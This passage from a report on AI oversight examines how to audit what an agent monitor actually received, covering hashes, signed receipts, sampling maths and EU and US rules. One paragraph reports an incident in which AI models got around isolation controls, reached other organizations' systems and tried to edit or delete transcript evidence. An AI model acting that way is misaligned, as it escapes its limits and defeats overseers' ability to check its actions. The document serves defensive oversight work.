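The second writer can also lose data. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records silently disappeared when two processes wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. If a monitor's proxy lost records this way, the comparison would wrongly suggest that many inputs had never been sent. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, has each recorder number its entries in sequence so that a lost entry leaves a visible gap, but this covers only the channels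 that have a recorder.

Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that the second writer should be outside the operator's control, because a proxy in the operator's own infrastructure is still on the operator's side. In his protocol, Sello, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with hashes of the input and output, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds. If the protocol were applied to monitoring, the monitor's provider would sign a hash of each request it received. The customer could not forge this record or delete it unnoticed.

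A receipt still can't reveal a call that nobody made, and a provider that colluded with the operator could sign a false receipt. The log could also return ten valid receipts when twenty exist, so a separate check is needed to confirm that none are missing. The main obstacle is that providers have to choose to issue receipts, and Figuera says that they have little reason to and that none currently do.

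## Who can audit the records, and what access do they need?

An independent record helps only if someone who doubts a verdict can obtain it. Access becomes harder when several parties rely on the same monitor and one of them prepares its input. Suppose a bank uses a coding agent made by a software developer. The developer's code filters each transcript and sends the result to a monitoring company. The company adds instructions, uses a model rented from a provider to produce a verdict, and returns the verdict to the developer, who passes it on to the bank. A regulator may ask about it later.

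These parties want different things from the preprocessing. The developer has reason to keep inputs short, since they cost less and it gains little from alarms about its own product. The bank wants to learn of dangerous actions but may insist that the developer first remove customers' names, which a regulator investigating a leak might need.

The developer could prepare two versions of a transcript, a full one for its own safety team and a masked one for the bank, and the monitor might flag one and pass the other. Both verdicts would be genuine, so the bank needs the input hash for the verdict it receives. It also needs to know how many times the monitor judged the run, because the developer could otherwise share only the most favorable verdict.

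### Six possible auditors

| Auditor | Records it can usually obtain | What it can recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Transcripts, filter code and input records | The filtered text and its hash |
| Monitoring company | The text it received, its own prompt and the verdicts | The hash and length of the full monitor input |
| Model provider | Requests as they arrived, and token counts | The hash of each request, and any cut made by its own software |
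| Bank | Verdicts, and logs of the systems the agent worked on | Which actions the transcript should contain |
| Outside auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Potentially everything, for the runs it may read |
| Regulator | Logs that the law lets it demand | Potentially everything, if the companies kept the text |

The safety team has the best access and needs a monitor that works. But a bad result would embarrass its employer, and the team may have written the filter itself. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft standard on AI logging, calls an organization's check on itself a first-party audit, a check by a customer a second-party audit, and a check by an independent auditing organization or a government agency a third-party audit.

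The monitoring company has a reason to want complete inputs, because a missed incident would hurt its reputation. But it may also depend on the developer for business, and it can't tell from the text it receives what the developer took out. It could at least refuse any transcript without a coverage list and the hash of the original. Only the provider can directly observe a cut made by its own software. It usually charges by the token, so it earns more from a complete transcript than from a shortened one, but it has some reason to keep quiet about its own faults.

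The bank has the strongest motive to check the records because it bears much of the loss if the agent does damage. It also has its own server logs, which the developer didn't write. If those logs show 40 commands during a run and the coverage list accounts for only 39, the bank can ask about the missing one without having read the transcript. But the bank has a conflict of interest too, since one of its own employees may have told the agent to break a rule.

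The company under audit usually pays the outside auditor, who may hope for another contract. A regulator has no such interest and has legal powers, but it often arrives after an incident, when some of the transcript text may be gone.

Each company also has a reason to withhold its records. The bank's contain customer data, the developer's contain the agent's instructions, and the monitoring company's contain the monitor's prompt, which a developer could use to train agents that pass the monitor's checks. An outside auditor can see all of these records only if a contract or law grants access.

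### Checking text without revealing it

An auditor can do much of the checking without seeing any transcript text. If the developer's input record and the monitoring company's log contain the same hash, the two companies handled the same text, and the auditor can confirm this for thousands of runs. But someone has to run the declared filter on the original transcript to check whether it produces that text.

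Hashes can also leak what they are supposed to protect. Anyone who suspects that a tool result was a ten-digit phone number can hash every possible number and look for a match. A computer that tries a billion per second can check all ten billion in ten seconds. A longer message is no safer if only one part is unknown, as in a standard payment notice with an account number at the end. A list with one hash per message is the best tool for finding a missing message, but also the riskiest to share. A single hash of the whole input is much harder to attack, because an outsider would usually have to guess all the unknown text at once.

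A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the computation, so nobody without the key can test guesses about the original text. If two companies share a key, an auditor without it can still see whether they recorded the same value, but can't confirm that the value belongs to a particular text. Giving the auditor the key makes that check possible, but it also lets the auditor test guesses about every message hashed with that key.

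A more selective method is to add a fresh random value to each message before hashing it and to keep the values secret. To reveal message 700, the developer gives the auditor the message and its random value, and the auditor recomputes that one hash. The other messages stay hidden. Racioppi's design for a recording proxy similarly uses hash commitments so that a company can disclose a sensitive argument later without filling its log with personal data. The developer must keep the random values for as long as it keeps the text, because nobody can check the hashes without them. It must also send the values to the monitoring company, or the two companies' hashes of the same message won't match.

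Brömme recommends that only hashes leave the company and that prompts, personal data and raw transcripts generally stay in controlled storage. This is sensible, but it makes every outside check depend on text that the audited company holds.

### Retention, supervised access and samples

An outsider can rebuild a monitor's input only while the transcript still exists. The EU's AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. An auditor who questions a monitor's verdict from November the following summer could find the transcript gone. The filter's code and settings also need to be kept for as long as the transcript.

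Supervised access lets an outside auditor recompute the monitor's inputs without taking the transcripts away. The auditor brings a copy of the declared filter to the developer's premises and runs it on every stored transcript. The program hashes the output and compares the hashes with those in the monitoring company's log, and the auditor leaves with a list of mismatches. If the filter is fixed, this takes little computing, even for thousands of runs.

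The auditor first has to confirm that the stored transcripts are the originals. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and accessed other organizations' systems. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Checking each transcript against a hash that an outside party received when it was recorded would expose later edits. Brömme also suggests hashing the verification reports and storing those hashes outside the company, which would make it harder for the company to rewrite an unfavorable audit.

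Some questions require a person to read the text, such as whether a summary left out one of the bank's rules. Reading everything would be expensive and would expose a great deal of customer data, so the auditor takes a sample. Suppose the agent made 10,000 runs in November, and in 40 of them the summary lost a rule. If the auditor reads 300 runs chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 3% chance of being in the sample:

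chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.97^40 ≈ 70%

The auditor can do better by looking where the fault is likely. Long runs are the ones that need summaries, so all 40 may be among the 800 longest. If the auditor reads only 60 runs from that group, each of the 40 has a 7.5% chance of selection:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.925^40 ≈ 96%

The auditor learns nothing from this about the other 9,200 runs, so it makes sense to use the remaining 240 readings on them. If all 240 are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1.2% of those runs are faulty. That still allows for roughly 110 faulty runs, so a clean sample doesn't justify saying that every summary followed the rules.

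The auditor has to choose which 300 runs to check, and must do so only after the developer has committed to the full list of runs and their hashes. A developer that knew the sample in advance could take special care with those runs. Drawing the sample soon after the end of each month would also help with privacy, because the developer could keep the selected transcripts for longer and delete the rest on schedule.

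### From a promise to a checkable claim

"The monitor sees everything" is a typical sales promise, and no record could settle it. It doesn't define "everything" or give a period. The earlier claim about filter 14 is a better start, and Zhao provides a worksheet for adding the missing details. Filled in for the bank, it might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The monitor receives every message that filter 14 keeps, uncut and in order |
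| Scope and period | All runs of the coding agent at the bank, November 1–30, 2026 |
| Records and writers | List of runs (the bank's network gateway); transcripts (the developer's harness); input records (the developer's filter code); requests and answers (the monitoring company); stored requests and token counts (the provider) |
| Supported if | The list of runs is complete, and every run has a request that matches the rebuilt input and reached the provider intact |
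| Contradicted if | At least one run's requests lack a message that filter 14 keeps |
| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds, in which case the auditor names the missing record |
| Out of reach | Text that the harness dropped before storage, cuts inside the provider's system too small for the token count to reveal, and whether the monitor made good use of its input |

The new claim is much narrower than the promise, and a buyer can see the difference clearly in the last row. Zhao's conditions also require that the auditor can obtain the records. If the monitoring company refuses to release its requests, nobody can check the bank's claim, however well it is worded.

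Four possible findings show how the rule would work:

| What the auditor finds | Verdict on the November claim |
|---|---|
| The developer's settings file shows that truncation was off, and no other record survives | Undecidable, because a setting doesn't record what the code sent |
| All 10,000 runs match, and the list of runs is complete | Supported |
| Run 381 has two requests, both logged in full, and neither contains message 700, which filter 14 keeps | Contradicted |
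| The monitoring company lost an hour of requests covering six runs, and the other 9,994 match | Undecidable, because of the lost log |

In the third case, the auditor needs both requests. If the log held only the first, the auditor couldn't tell whether message 700 was in the second, so an accusation would be premature.

An "undecidable" verdict should not count as a pass. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle the verdict. The bank could decide this in its contract, for instance by treating more than ten undecidable runs a month as a breach, which would give the developer a reason to preserve its logs.

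The auditor and developer should agree on the decision rule before anyone opens the records, as ordinary assurance engagements require. Otherwise, the developer could argue afterward that message 700 was unimportant. Zhao's method leaves out other parts of professional auditing, including sampling, auditor independence and how large an error must be to matter.

### What the rules require in December 2026

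None of the main current rules explicitly requires a company to record what its monitor received. The closest is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help identify risks, follow a product after its release, and monitor its operation.

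The article mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Even there, the law only requires the log to include inputs for which a search led to a match. The equivalent for an agent monitor would be to keep the inputs that led to alarms and discard those that led to "no concern" verdicts, but an investigator of a missed incident would need the discarded inputs.

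A regulator could argue that a shortened monitor input is an event relevant to risk. Racioppi goes further and considers demonstrable completeness and integrity the decisive properties under Article 12. That would be a good rule, but the article doesn't require it. Zhao's reading is closer to the text. On that reading, the law requires logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

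The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, also postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Whether a coding agent falls into either group depends on its use or on the product that contains it.

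Once the rules apply, an authority that gives its reasons can demand a high-risk system's logs from the company that provides it. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* limits this duty to logs under that company's control. In the bank's case, the monitoring company and the model provider hold the requests that reached the monitor, so the developer might truthfully answer that it doesn't have them.

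#### Draft standards

Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical basis for logging, while a European one, EN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. Companies that follow the European standard are to be presumed to comply with the law. According to Zhao, the international standard was at the final-draft stage in September and the European one was awaiting approval.

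Under the general and design requirements in the 2025 draft of the international standard, a company chooses which events to log based on risk. The log should include inputs relevant to detecting an event, recorded at a frequency that is technically feasible and lets the company manage the risk. Possible sources include communication between an AI system and its components, which could cover requests to a monitor. A company could therefore log monitor inputs or decide that the risk doesn't justify it. Its technical documentation would have to explain and justify the criteria for that choice, so an auditor could at least challenge them.

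According to VDE, a German technology association, the European draft's topics include implementing logging, choosing which events to log through risk management, and supporting monitoring after a product's release. None of the topics VDE lists is specific to a monitor model's input, though one of them could still include a requirement about it.

Other drafts have similar gaps. Zhao found that a proposed internet standard for identifying AI agents requires tamper-evident audit records. However, its seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A draft from NIST, the US standards institute, covers the documentation of models and data sets but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for controls such as approval steps, and presumably none for a monitor's filter. Zhao wants future guidance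 to require a named second writer to record each class of important action, and routine comparison of the two records. Extending that requirement to calls to a monitor would close much of the gap.

#### The White House accord

The most immediate change in the United States is a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on September 29, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord has four layers: internal controls, a team that checks whether "controls, monitoring and detection" work as intended, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing, and oversight by an independent board committee. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

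The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates in early December. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

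The accord also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore negotiate its auditor's access. An auditor could interview staff, read policies and report that monitoring works without comparing a transcript with the input the monitor received.

An auditor checking whether a monitor works has good grounds to ask for input records, because a monitor that receives half of each transcript isn't working as intended. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. The internal standards due in January would be a good place to require an input record for every verdict and to give the outside auditor the right to rebuild a sample of the inputs.
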